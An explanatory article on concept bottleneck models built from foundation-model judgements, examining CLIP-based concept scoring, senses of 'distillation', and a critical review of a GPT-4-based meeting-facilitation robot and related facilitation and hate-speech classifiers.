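# Distilling a foundation model's social judgements into a concept bottleneck model, and how much zero-shot accuracy interpretable concept layers keep

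## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it mean to distil a foundation model into one?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of named, human-readable properties, called concepts, and then computes its decision from those scores alone. A CBM for knee x-rays might score "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing" before grading arthritis. A CBM for group meetings might score "participant is passive" before advising the leader to draw that person in. A doctor or leader who doubts the output can check the scores behind it.

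Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data for use in many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and CLIP, an older OpenAI model that relates images to text. Their internal values have no labels, so a user who gets a wrong answer has little to inspect. Researchers have therefore tried to transfer foundation models' judgements to CBMs. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a robot that advises the leaders of online group meetings. In *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models*, they describe their method as distilling GPT-4's social understanding into a CBM. "Distil" has a strict meaning in machine learning, but many researchers working on CBMs, including Zhao, Tan and colleagues, use the word loosely.

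### The concept scorer and the decision layer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the usual notation in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but the idea is older. They cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from their attributes, and that ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. In their notation, a concept scorer g turns an input x into k concept scores, and a decision layer f turns those scores into a decision, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The scorer is usually a deep network, while the decision layer is typically a weighted sum that fits on a page.

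A made-up decision layer for the meeting case, with two concepts and their weights, could look like this:

logit = −1 + 0.8 × "one person dominates" − 0.6 × "peers give support"

The logit is a raw score, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it into a probability that the leader should step in. With a score of 2 for dominance and 1 for support, the logit is −1 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the probability is 0.5. Each extra point of dominance multiplies the odds of a recommendation to step in by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and each extra point of support multiplies them by about 0.55. If the leader thinks the dominance score should have been 1, she can overwrite it, which lowers the logit to −0.8 and the probability to about 0.31.

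The formula doesn't explain why the scorer gave dominance a 2. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, call this selective interpretability, meaning that people can inspect how the concepts lead to the decision but not how the input leads to the concepts. The design also assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the decision. If the list for meetings has no entry for a participant in tears, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information gets into the scores of other concepts, which researchers call leakage.

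### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training a model on examples that each contain three things: an input, the correct concept values and the correct decision. In independent training, the scorer learns to predict the concepts from the input, and the decision layer learns to predict the decision from the true concept values. In sequential training, the scorer learns first, and the decision layer then learns from the scorer's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the decision error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training without the concept labels, and when λ is very large, it is close to sequential training.

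They tested all three on 36,369 knee x-ray examples with 10 clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and the bird error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

| Training | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
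| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than six under the other two training methods.

Joint training does best on the bird task because its scorer can adjust the concept scores to improve the final answer, but this can defeat the purpose of the model. In an experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), jointly trained models with a single concept made far fewer errors than a decision layer given that concept's true value, so the score must have carried information besides the concept. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but its decision layer learns from clean concept values and then has to work with noisy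 predicted ones, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains. Sequential training removes this mismatch, and its scorer is trained without the final answers. Most CBMs that draw on foundation models are trained sequentially.

### Why foundation models took over the labelling

Producing the triples takes a lot of labelling. For the bird photographs, 112 attributes on 11,788 images come to about 1.3 million labels. These were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. For example, if more than half of the crow images were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crow images that label. The x-ray concepts needed radiologists to label them. To add a concept, annotators have to go through the whole training set again. Koh and colleagues list the need for concept labels as a drawback of the method, and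 Knab and colleagues write that the assumption of a fully labelled dataset "rarely holds in practice".

A foundation model can supply the concept labels from a written description of each concept. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe two ways to do this for images. The developer can ask a model that accepts images whether the concept is present in each training image, or can measure how similar the image is to the concept's description. A language model can also write the list of concepts, so human annotators have little left to provide except the final class labels. The field has grown quickly since this became possible, and Knab and colleagues attribute part of the increase to language and vision-language models. Of the papers they surveyed, 11 date from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025.

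Cheap labels are useful only if they are right, and measuring that takes more than one number.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of cases a model answers correctly. For a yes-or-no question, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low.

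The dataset behind the meeting robot shows why all four metrics are necessary. Experts marked 358 of its 517 one-minute segments as moments that called for a facilitator intervention, meaning an action by the person leading the meeting. A rule that always answered "yes" would score 69.2% on accuracy and precision, 100% on recall and 81.8% on F1. A hypothetical model that found 300 of the 358 moments and raised 30 false alarms would have lower recall (83.8%) but higher precision (90.9%), accuracy (83.0%) and F1 (87.2%). High recall on data like these means little unless the precision is also known. Some studies add the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case; guessing yields 0.5.

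Debole and colleagues measured the precision and recall of machine-made concept labels against existing human ones, and found that quality varied widely. On bird photographs, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, reached 92% and 66%, so it seldom asserted a false attribute but missed a third of the true ones. On synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP reached only 32% precision and 30% recall. The colours and shapes themselves are ordinary, so Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures are too unlike these models' training data. A developer therefore cannot assume that a foundation model that labels birds well will also label a new domain well.

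### How CLIP classifies without examples

Many concept scorers for images start from CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, or fixed-length lists of numbers, in the same space. Within each training batch of 32,768 pairs, the encoders learn to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and to lower it for every wrong combination. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

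This is enough for zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories for which CLIP received no labelled examples. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", as *Generative Models* (2026) describes, and the text encoder embeds the resulting phrases. CLIP picks the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity with the image. To get probabilities, it multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and applies the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The formula in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses a factor of 100, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. If an image has similarity 0.28 with "a photo of a heron" and 0.25 with "a photo of a crane", the logits are 28 and 25, and the heron gets a probability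 of about 95%.

Radford and colleagues' model, CLIP, matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 had learned from. A zero-shot model may already have seen herons in training. Radford and colleagues searched for every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia when they assembled CLIP's training pairs.

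The same comparison also produces concept scores. If the text is "has feathers" instead of "a photo of a heron", the cosine similarity roughly measures how feathery the image is, without further training.

### Three procedures that share the name "distillation"

The strict sense of "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A small student model learns to reproduce the full probability distribution that a large teacher model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose the teacher gives a picture 90% for cat, 9% for lynx and 1% for lorry. The distribution shows that the picture looks more like a lynx than a lorry, which the label "cat" alone would not. Hinton and colleagues make the small values easier to learn from by dividing the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the three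 values become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), already used the term more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge "from a cumbersome model to a convenient model". Researchers working on CBMs use it for at least three procedures.

**The large model scores the concepts at every use.** In the meeting robot, GPT-4 reads the transcript of each segment and scores a fixed list of concepts. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the two-concept example above, then turns the scores into a yes or no on whether the leader should step in. Only the logistic regression is trained, using the experts' markings, and GPT-4's own judgement on that question isn't used. This is hardly distillation by the strict definition, because no student imitates a teacher. GPT-4 remains part of the finished system and has to run for every minute of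 every meeting, and users can't see how it arrives at a 5 on "passive" for a participant. Debole and colleagues describe image classifiers with the same structure, which apply a linear decision layer directly to CLIP's similarity scores and must run CLIP on every new image.

**The large model labels the training data, and a smaller scorer learns from the labels.** Debole and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that a CBM "distills" the concepts of a vision-language model. Label-free CBMs train their own image network to predict CLIP's similarity scores, and another design trains one on labels from Grounding DINO. The labelling model is no longer needed after training. But the new scorer is still an opaque network, and it may have learned the labeller's errors.

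A system that no longer needs its labeller may still need a foundation model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which an object detector, OWLv2, marks the concepts that appear in each training image, and a small layer learns to predict those marks from CLIP's image embedding. After training, OWLv2 is unnecessary, but CLIP still has to process each image. A second small layer computes concept scores for the class names, so the user can add a class by typing its name. An ordinary CBM cannot do this because its decision layer has weights only for the classes it was trained on.

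**A concept layer learns to reproduce the large model's own output distribution.** *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP with a method called EZPC, which is the closest of the three procedures to the strict sense. EZPC multiplies CLIP's embeddings by a matrix A with one column per concept, which turns an image embedding v into a list of concept scores vA and a class name's embedding t into tA. To score a class, it multiplies the image's score on each concept by the class name's score on that concept, then adds up the products. "Has feathers" therefore adds a lot to the score for "heron" when both the image and the word "heron" score high on it. Because the class score is this sum, each concept's share in the decision is exact.

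The columns of A start out as CLIP's embeddings of the concept phrases. Training then minimises two quantities:

total loss = matching loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The matching loss is the average squared distance between A and its starting values, which keeps each column close to the phrase that names it. The reconstruction loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities produced from the concept scores and those produced by CLIP, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The λ here weights agreement with CLIP and is unrelated to the λ of joint training. Neither loss uses the correct class of an image, so EZPC is trained to match CLIP's predictions, including its errors. The meeting robot's decision layer is instead trained to match human experts and can differ from GPT-4.

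EZPC also still needs CLIP, because CLIP's image encoder has to embed every new picture and its text encoder every new class name. EZPC makes the last step, from embedding to class, interpretable, but the encoders remain opaque.

### A social-perception model distilled without concepts

By contrast, *Robust Understanding of Human-Robot Social Interactions through Multimodal Distillation* (Bian, Chollet and Guha, 2025) applies distillation to social judgement without using concepts. Its models take the first second of an encounter between a person and a robot and predict whether the person wants to interact, with what attitude, and through which action, such as a handshake or a punch. The teacher is a network with 48.5 million parameters, specialised for this task and not a foundation model. It receives raw video frames together with body pose, face, hands and gaze. The student has 0.43 million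 parameters and receives only the positions of 17 points on the body.

The student learns from both the correct answers and the teacher's internal representation of each clip. Training pulls the two models' representations of the same clip together and pushes those of different clips apart. Bian and colleagues also blanked out or scrambled 30% of the body points and 30% of the frames, which damages 51% of the input. On one dataset of 290 sequences, the student given this damaged input averaged 66.7% accuracy over the three predictions without a teacher and 81.4% with one. When it imitated only the teacher's output probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense, it reached 72.6%. The teacher reached 87.7% with intact input from all its sources.

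After training, the student runs without the teacher and needs about 1,900 times fewer arithmetic operations per clip. (The paper's abstract puts the student's operations at about 0.5% of the teacher's, which is ten times too high according to the paper's own table.) Distillation is usually meant to save computation in this way, but the meeting robot and EZPC don't, because they still run GPT-4 and CLIP respectively. However, the student represents a clip as a list of unnamed numbers, as the teacher does, so it has no score for "passive" or "hostile" that a person could read or overwrite.

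## How did a meeting robot use GPT-4's social judgements, and did it beat GPT-4?

The meeting robot gives a leader scores on concepts such as "Passive" and "Sad". Zhao and colleagues report that the robot's CBM matched an expert's judgement better than GPT-4 did when asked directly. However, the CBM had learned from hundreds of the expert's decisions, while GPT-4 had seen a handful at most, so the result doesn't show that using concepts caused the better match.

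The study appeared as a preprint in August 2025. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists no later journal or conference version.

### The meetings and the labels

Zhao and colleagues used eight full-length recordings of Zoom meetings. The meetings were part of a three-session programme in which people in rural communities set goals, tried to carry them out and then adjusted them. Some goals were about relationships, such as repairing a lost connection or asking for help, and others were about mental or physical health, including substance use. The facilitators had at least a college degree in behavioural science and had taken an eight-hour course on handling sensitive discussions.

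Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produced time-stamped transcripts. A social science expert marked the times that called for a facilitator to intervene and wrote down the reasons. Zhao and colleagues then cut out 60-second segments. Each positive segment is the minute just before a marked time. For negative segments, they divided unmarked stretches of at least five minutes into separate minutes. This gave 358 positive and 159 negative segments, 517 in all.

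The procedure leaves out many borderline minutes. Suppose the expert marked a meeting ten minutes in and again four minutes later. The minute before each mark becomes a positive segment, but the dataset omits the other three minutes between the marks because the gap is shorter than five minutes. In a live meeting, the robot would have to decide on those minutes too, and they are probably among the harder ones, since the group has just needed help or is about to need it. The 159 negatives also come from at most 31 stretches, because each stretch supplies at least five. Neighbouring minutes of one conversation tend to be similar, so the negatives are less varied than 159 unrelated minutes would be.

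The labels follow one expert's sense of when to step in, and people with relevant training differ on this. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, asked ten specialists in computational social science to judge hundreds of six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions. Seven were very cautious about intervening, and three were somewhat more willing. In the sharpest disagreements, half wanted to encourage the speakers and half wanted to restrain them. Their reasons suggest they focused on different comments in the same excerpt. A model trained on one expert's labels will learn that expert's threshold for intervening, along with anything more general about meetings.

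### From speech to advice

The robot is meant to sit beside the facilitator and send the meeting's audio to a secure server, where Whisper transcribes it. Three components, which Zhao and colleagues call agents, then process the transcript.

The Concept Extractor is GPT-4, which scores a list of concepts that human experts defined. Some concepts are yes-or-no, some are numbers such as counts, and some are ratings on a scale. The Context Integrator updates a running summary of the meeting after each segment. If the decision layer recommends an intervention, the Intervention Advisor writes a suggestion for the facilitator. Its prompt contains the running summary, the current concept scores, the session's planned steps, the raw transcript and a few examples of expert interventions. The robot shows the suggestion on its screen and can read it aloud.

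The decision layer is a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, which means that training looks for the weights w that minimise

prediction error + α × [ρ × Σ|w| + (1 − ρ)/2 × Σw²]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and ρ sets the mix of its two parts. The sum of absolute weights pushes the weights of unhelpful concepts to exactly zero, which shortens the list a facilitator has to read. The sum of squares shrinks large weights and spreads weight across correlated concepts. The penalty helps keep the formula from fitting noise in a dataset of only a few hundred examples.

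The decision layer receives the segment's concept scores but not the running summary, so its yes-or-no decision depends on a single minute of talk. The wording of the advice draws on the whole meeting so far.

Zhao and colleagues give three examples of the advice. After a round of introductions, the Advisor suggested a structured goal-setting activity, the next step in the session plan. When a participant's story about a disaster pulled the group off topic, it suggested returning to a review of progress. After someone spoke about loneliness, it suggested that the facilitator encourage the other members to offer support.

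All three suggestions are sensible, but they are selected examples. Zhao and colleagues assessed the advice only qualitatively, so the share of poor suggestions is unknown. The concepts may also contribute little to the advice beyond its timing, because the Advisor reads the raw transcript and could probably write much the same text without concept scores.

A facilitator can't see how GPT-4 assigns scores or how the Advisor chooses its words, and so can check only the step from scores to yes or no. The facilitator also relies on a list of concepts that somebody else wrote, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the system's quality depends on the quality of that list.

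Zhao and colleagues write under limitations that the current system relies solely on transcribed text, although the abstract describes the robot as analysing "multimodal meeting data", meaning several kinds of input such as sound and video. The system uses no information about gaze, posture, facial expression or tone of voice. If a participant cries without speaking and nobody mentions it, the crying doesn't appear in the transcript, and GPT-4 has to infer "Sad" from words alone.

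### Reading the weights

Zhao and colleagues give the values of the seven weights they discuss, and add an odds ratio for each of the four positive ones. The odds ratio should equal e^weight, the factor by which one extra unit of the concept multiplies the odds of a recommendation to step in.

| Concept | Weight | e^weight | Reported odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Issue | 0.644 | 1.904 | 1.984 |
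| Missed Session Question | 0.554 | 1.740 | 1.741 |
| Sad | 0.463 | 1.589 | 1.589 |
| Goal Barrier Discussion Scale | 0.446 | 1.562 | 1.562 |
| Goal Refine Count | −0.238 | 0.788 | not given |
| Goal Peer Support Question | −0.283 | 0.754 | not given |
| Admiration | −0.524 | 0.592 | not given |

The calculated and reported values match to within rounding, except for "Privacy Issue". Its reported weight of 0.644 gives an odds ratio of 1.90, but the reported odds ratio is 1.984, which would need a weight of 0.685. One of the two reported numbers is probably a misprint. Zhao and colleagues write that a privacy issue nearly doubles the odds, which is true for either odds ratio.

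Nearly doubling the odds raises the probability by a much smaller factor. If the formula would otherwise give a segment a probability of 69.2%, the share of positives in the dataset, its odds are 0.692/0.308, or about 2.25. One unit of "Privacy Issue" raises the odds to 4.29, which is a probability of 81%. One unit of "Admiration" lowers them to 1.33, or 57%. With a cut-off at 50%, the answer is "yes" in both cases.

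The table's ranking of concepts by weight is also meaningful only if Zhao and colleagues first put all the concepts on a common scale. A yes-or-no concept can rise by only one unit, while "Passive" takes values from 0 to 5 in the paper's examples. If "Goal Barrier Discussion Scale" has the same range and the weights apply to the raw scores, moving from the bottom to the top of that scale multiplies the odds by e^(5 × 0.446), or about 9.3. It would then matter more than "Privacy Issue" despite its smaller weight.

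They interpret the positive weights as a priority for moments of distress, disrupted participation and reflection on goals, and the negative weights as a sign that the model avoids interrupting a group that is working well. "Sad" and "Admiration" fit this account, but "Privacy Issue" is harder to explain. It refers to another adult in the participant's space. A camera could show this, but a transcript would reveal it only if somebody mentioned the other adult or that adult spoke. The concept may partly mark the minutes in which a facilitator asks whether everyone is alone. "Missed Session Question" might likewise mark the time when people catch up on earlier sessions. If the expert marked many interventions early in the meetings, both concepts would get positive weights just because they indicate the time. Adding the minutes since the start of the meeting to the formula would test this.

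Zhao and colleagues call two of the negative weights counterintuitive. A higher score on "Afraid" or "Goal Difficulty Scale" makes a recommendation to step in less likely. They suggest that fear or a difficult goal isn't enough on its own to warrant an intervention, but that would explain a weight near zero, not a negative one.

A more likely reason is that the concepts overlap. Suppose that participants who sound afraid usually sound sad as well. "Sad" then already raises the odds of intervention in those minutes, and the weight of "Afraid" only reflects how minutes with both emotions differ from minutes with sadness alone. That weight can be negative even if the expert intervened more often than usual when someone was afraid, so a facilitator who looked at it alone would misread it.

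"Passive" must also have a negative weight, because lowering its score from 5 to 0 changes a "no" to a "yes" in one of the paper's two examples of concept correction. Most leaders would see a passive participant as a reason to step in. The signs of these weights therefore only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the model's reasoning "mirrors human expertise".

### A recall of 0.991

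For the comparison, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether an intervention was needed, both zero-shot and few-shot (with worked examples in the prompt). They averaged several runs because GPT-4's answers vary. They evaluated the CBM by five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into five parts, trained on four of them (about 414 segments), tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

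The CBM did better than GPT-4 in both settings, and its recall was 0.991. Zhao and colleagues report the other scores only in a figure. They call the advantage significant but don't mention a significance test in their section on statistical analysis.

On these data, the recall is less impressive than it looks, since a rule that always answers "yes" reaches 100%. A recall of 0.991 means that the CBM missed about three of the 358 positives. How good it is otherwise depends on how many of the 159 negatives set off a false alarm:

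| False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 91.7% | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| 80 | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| 120 | 76.2% | 74.7% | 85.2% |
| 159 | 68.7% | 69.1% | 81.4% |

Recall is the same and F1 stays above 80% in every row, yet the CBM would be almost perfect in the first row and slightly worse in the last than always answering "yes", which gives an F1 of 81.8%. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence here as well. The most informative number for a facilitator would be the share of quiet minutes in which the robot stays quiet.

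Precision would also fall in a meeting that called for fewer interventions. If the CBM raises a false alarm in half of the negative minutes, its precision on this dataset is about 82%. If only 30% of the minutes in a meeting called for an intervention, its precision would fall to 46%, and more than half of its suggestions would be unnecessary. A 30% rate is plausible, because the specialists whom Tsirmpas and colleagues surveyed wanted to encourage the speakers in roughly 20% to 40% of the excerpts, although an excerpt of six comments isn't the same unit as a minute of talk.

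### Did the concepts cause the gain?

Zhao and colleagues argue that, for complex social tasks, the most valuable thing to transfer to a robot is an expert's way of seeing the situation. The CBM translates a messy conversation into the terms an expert would use, which makes the remaining decision much simpler. The argument is reasonable when the dataset is small, because a formula with a limited number of meaningful inputs can learn from 414 examples, while a large network that starts from raw transcripts might memorise them.

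But the experiment changed two things at once, because the CBM had both concepts and hundreds of training labels, and zero-shot GPT-4 had neither. Few-shot GPT-4 had only the examples in its prompt.

The labels help a lot even without the concepts. If every concept weight were zero, the logistic regression would still learn a constant term of ln(358/159), or 0.81. This corresponds to a 69.2% probability of intervention, so the regression would predict an intervention every time. Zero-shot GPT-4 had no examples from which to learn that this expert wanted an intervention in about seven in ten segments. On such a dataset, a model that often predicts an intervention would do much better than one that rarely does, even if both ranked the segments in the right order.

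The way the segments were selected may also have helped the CBM. Positive segments end at a moment the expert marked, while negative segments come from long stretches in which the group needed no help. A model trained on these labels can learn to tell one phase of a meeting from another, such as a facilitator's round of questions from a conversation among the participants. The negative weights for "Admiration" and "Goal Peer Support Question" would fit that pattern. Such a model would score well on the dataset even if it couldn't pick out the right minute within a phase. GPT-4 had little or no chance to learn how the segments were selected.

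Three controls are missing that could separate these explanations, and all of them could use the existing recordings:

- **A classifier trained on text embeddings.** The developer would turn each transcript into an embedding and train a logistic regression on it with the same labels and folds. An embedding has no named concepts, so if this classifier did as well as the CBM, the labels would be enough to explain the gain.
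- **A tuned threshold for GPT-4.** GPT-4 could rate the need for an intervention from 0 to 10, and the developer could choose the cut-off on the training segments. This would keep GPT-4's own judgement and adjust only its readiness to say "yes".
- **A fine-tuned language model.** Further training on the expert's labels would produce an opaque model with the same information as the CBM. The difference between the two would show what the bottleneck costs or saves in accuracy.

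Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons on other data, and in both, models trained without concepts did better than at least some untrained models. Tsirmpas and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a comparatively small text model, to predict from a comment and the three before it whether a facilitator would speak next. They compared it with six open-source language models that were given instructions but not trained on the task. The discussions came from online forums, formal debates, radio and television programmes, and groups in which people shared personal stories. The table gives separate F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers over all datasets for four of the models.

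| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 for "yes" | F1 for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.400 | 0.555 | 0.478 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.316 | 0.986 | 0.476 | 0.007 |
| Llama 8B | 0.313 | 0.677 | 0.425 | 0.388 |
| Llama 70B | 0.253 | 0.197 | 0.194 | 0.659 |

OLMo 7B reached almost the same recall as the meeting robot's CBM by answering "yes" to nearly everything. Its F1 for "yes" is nearly equal to ModernBERT's, and the problem is visible only in its F1 for "no". Llama 70B made the opposite mistake and missed four out of five interventions. The untrained models thus varied widely in how often they called for intervention, and a tuned threshold might reduce this kind of error. ModernBERT was more balanced, and its users can move the threshold to make it more cautious or more active.

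Even so, 60% of ModernBERT's "yes" answers were wrong. Tsirmpas and colleagues attribute the limited performance partly to the labels, because everything a professional facilitator says is labelled as an intervention, even a thank-you. The meeting study's expert marked interventions deliberately, so its labels may be cleaner.

Training produced a larger gain in the second study. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 16,000 group conversations, which they turned into about 217,000 decisions on whether an AI assistant should speak or stay silent. Fine-tuning raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "speak" and "stay silent", from 0.325 to 0.747 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.499 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1-mini. None of the models tested used a concept layer.

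Part of the improvement came from learning how often to speak. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B spoke in 75% of the turns in which it should have stayed silent. Training cut this to 5%, but the trained model stayed silent in almost half of the turns in which it should have spoken. Without training, Qwen3-8B stayed silent every time and still reached a macro F1 of 0.466, well above the untrained Llama.

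Nama and colleagues reduced such misses in a smaller Llama model with a second round of training, whose rewards weighted the two kinds of error differently. Recall rose from 0.479 to 0.814, but the share of silent turns that the model interrupted rose from 4.4% to 22.7%, and macro F1 fell from 0.740 to 0.673. Developers can often raise recall by accepting more false alarms, so the meeting robot's recall of 0.991 is hard to judge without its false-alarm rate.

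We can't assume gains of this size for the meeting robot. Nama and colleagues trained on about 173,000 invented examples, while Zhao and colleagues had a few hundred real ones. The assistant in the invented conversations mostly supplies facts, definitions or summaries, and a trained model may have learned patterns specific to the language model that wrote them. The results do show that training on labels can greatly improve a model's timing without any concepts. The concepts may therefore account for much of the gain that Zhao and colleagues report, or for none of it.

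### Tests with newer models

Later models have long surpassed GPT-4, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the same meetings with a current model. The outcome is hard to guess. A better model might score the concepts more accurately, which would help the CBM, but it might also give better direct answers, which would leave the CBM less room to improve on them.

In the closest recent test, a language model used readable rules instead of concept scores. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, facilitate text chats among three people. The groups discussed policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity. After each message, the model decided whether to speak and what to say, following a playbook of 53 written rules. Other language-model components had derived these rules from earlier conversations, participants' feedback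 and the outcomes. The facilitating model received no further training.

Liu and colleagues compared this playbook with instructions they wrote by hand for each type of task. A second Gemini model judged which action was better at 736 decision points from conversations not used for learning. The playbook won 61.4% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

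They then used the playbook in 462 live conversations. The facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns than with the handwritten instructions, and participants reported feeling more comfortable speaking and experiencing less friction. The comparison groups came from an earlier round of data collection, so differences between the rounds may explain some of these results.

These results show that a newer model can become more selective about speaking when it draws on records of real conversations, and that the lessons can be written so people can read them. Liu and colleagues didn't test a concept bottleneck with such a model, so the results don't show how well one would perform. They compared the playbook with other instructions, not with a trained classifier.

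The playbook is also readable in a weaker sense than a CBM, in which the scores and weights fully determine the yes or no. With the playbook, the model itself generates the rule citations for each decision, and the cited rules may not be what produced the decision.

Good timing by an expert's standard may still not improve a meeting. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided by text chat how to divide a donation among charities. One experiment compared three frontier models as facilitators, and the other compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Language model facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with an expert's markings on recorded meetings, which doesn't show whether participants would set better goals or feel better supported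 if the robot helped their facilitator.

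## Does the same approach work for judging hate speech and other text?

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) presents the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM), which sorts online comments into classes such as hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate, for example with facts or appeals to empathy). SCBM did far better than language models that answered directly, but only about as well as ordinary text models trained on the same labels. The meeting study did not include the second comparison. Like the meeting robot, SCBM needs a large language model to score every new text.

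### Adjectives as concepts

Earlier text models used short phrases as concepts, which could name a topic ("personal threats") or a style ("irony or sarcasm"). Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues use only adjectives, because they describe tone and intent and a reader can easily check them against a comment. Social scientists started with definitions and adjectives from research on hate and counter speech and expanded them into a list of about 240 adjectives, from "dehumanizing" and "sexist" to "conciliatory" and "fact-based".

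The concept scorer is Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters. For each adjective, it receives a prompt that gives it the role of an expert in social psychology, shows the comment and asks whether the adjective fits. Language models normally draw each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. SCBM avoids this by adding up the probabilities themselves:

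score of an adjective = sum of P(token | prompt) over all first tokens that spell "yes"

The sum covers variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES". The same prompt therefore always yields the same score, which can be any value between 0 and 1. The score misses affirmative answers that begin differently, such as "It does". It also doesn't distinguish an adjective that fits partly from one for which Llama's answer is uncertain.

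The method needs access to token probabilities, so Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used an open model. It also needs one prompt per adjective for every text, or about 2 million prompts for the 8,541 posts in their German dataset. To save time, they store the computation for the part of the prompt that never changes.

### From adjectives to a class

A learned "relevance gate" then decides how much each adjective counts. If v is the list of a text's adjective scores, the gated scores are

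z = sigmoid(W × v) · v

Sigmoid is another name for the logistic function, and the last multiplication is done separately for each adjective. The learned matrix W has one row and one column per adjective, so the gate for "hostile" can depend on the scores of all the other adjectives. An adjective may count fully in one comment and hardly at all in another. A small neural network with one hidden layer turns the gated scores into class probabilities. Together, the gate and this network have about 76,000 trainable parameters, while Llama stays unchanged.

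One Reddit comment in the tests replies to a complaint that a film about the band Queen is inaccurate. The commenter didn't know enough about Queen to notice and enjoyed the film a lot. With made-up numbers, SCBM would process it as follows:

1. For "conciliatory", Llama gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.05 and "YES" 0.02, so the score is 0.62. For "hostile", the total is 0.04.
2. The matrix W produces a value of 1.4 for "conciliatory", which the sigmoid turns into a gate of 0.80. The gated score is 0.62 × 0.80, or about 0.50. With a gate of 0.90, "hostile" stays at about 0.04.
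3. The small network turns all the gated scores into logits of 1.2 for counter speech, 0.3 for neutral speech and −1.0 for hate speech. The softmax converts these into 66%, 27% and 7%.

SCBM's explanation is a list of the adjectives with the highest gated scores. The real list for this comment starts with "differentiating", "moderating", "conciliatory" and "amused", which suit a friendly disagreement, but it also includes "exclusionary", which does not fit.

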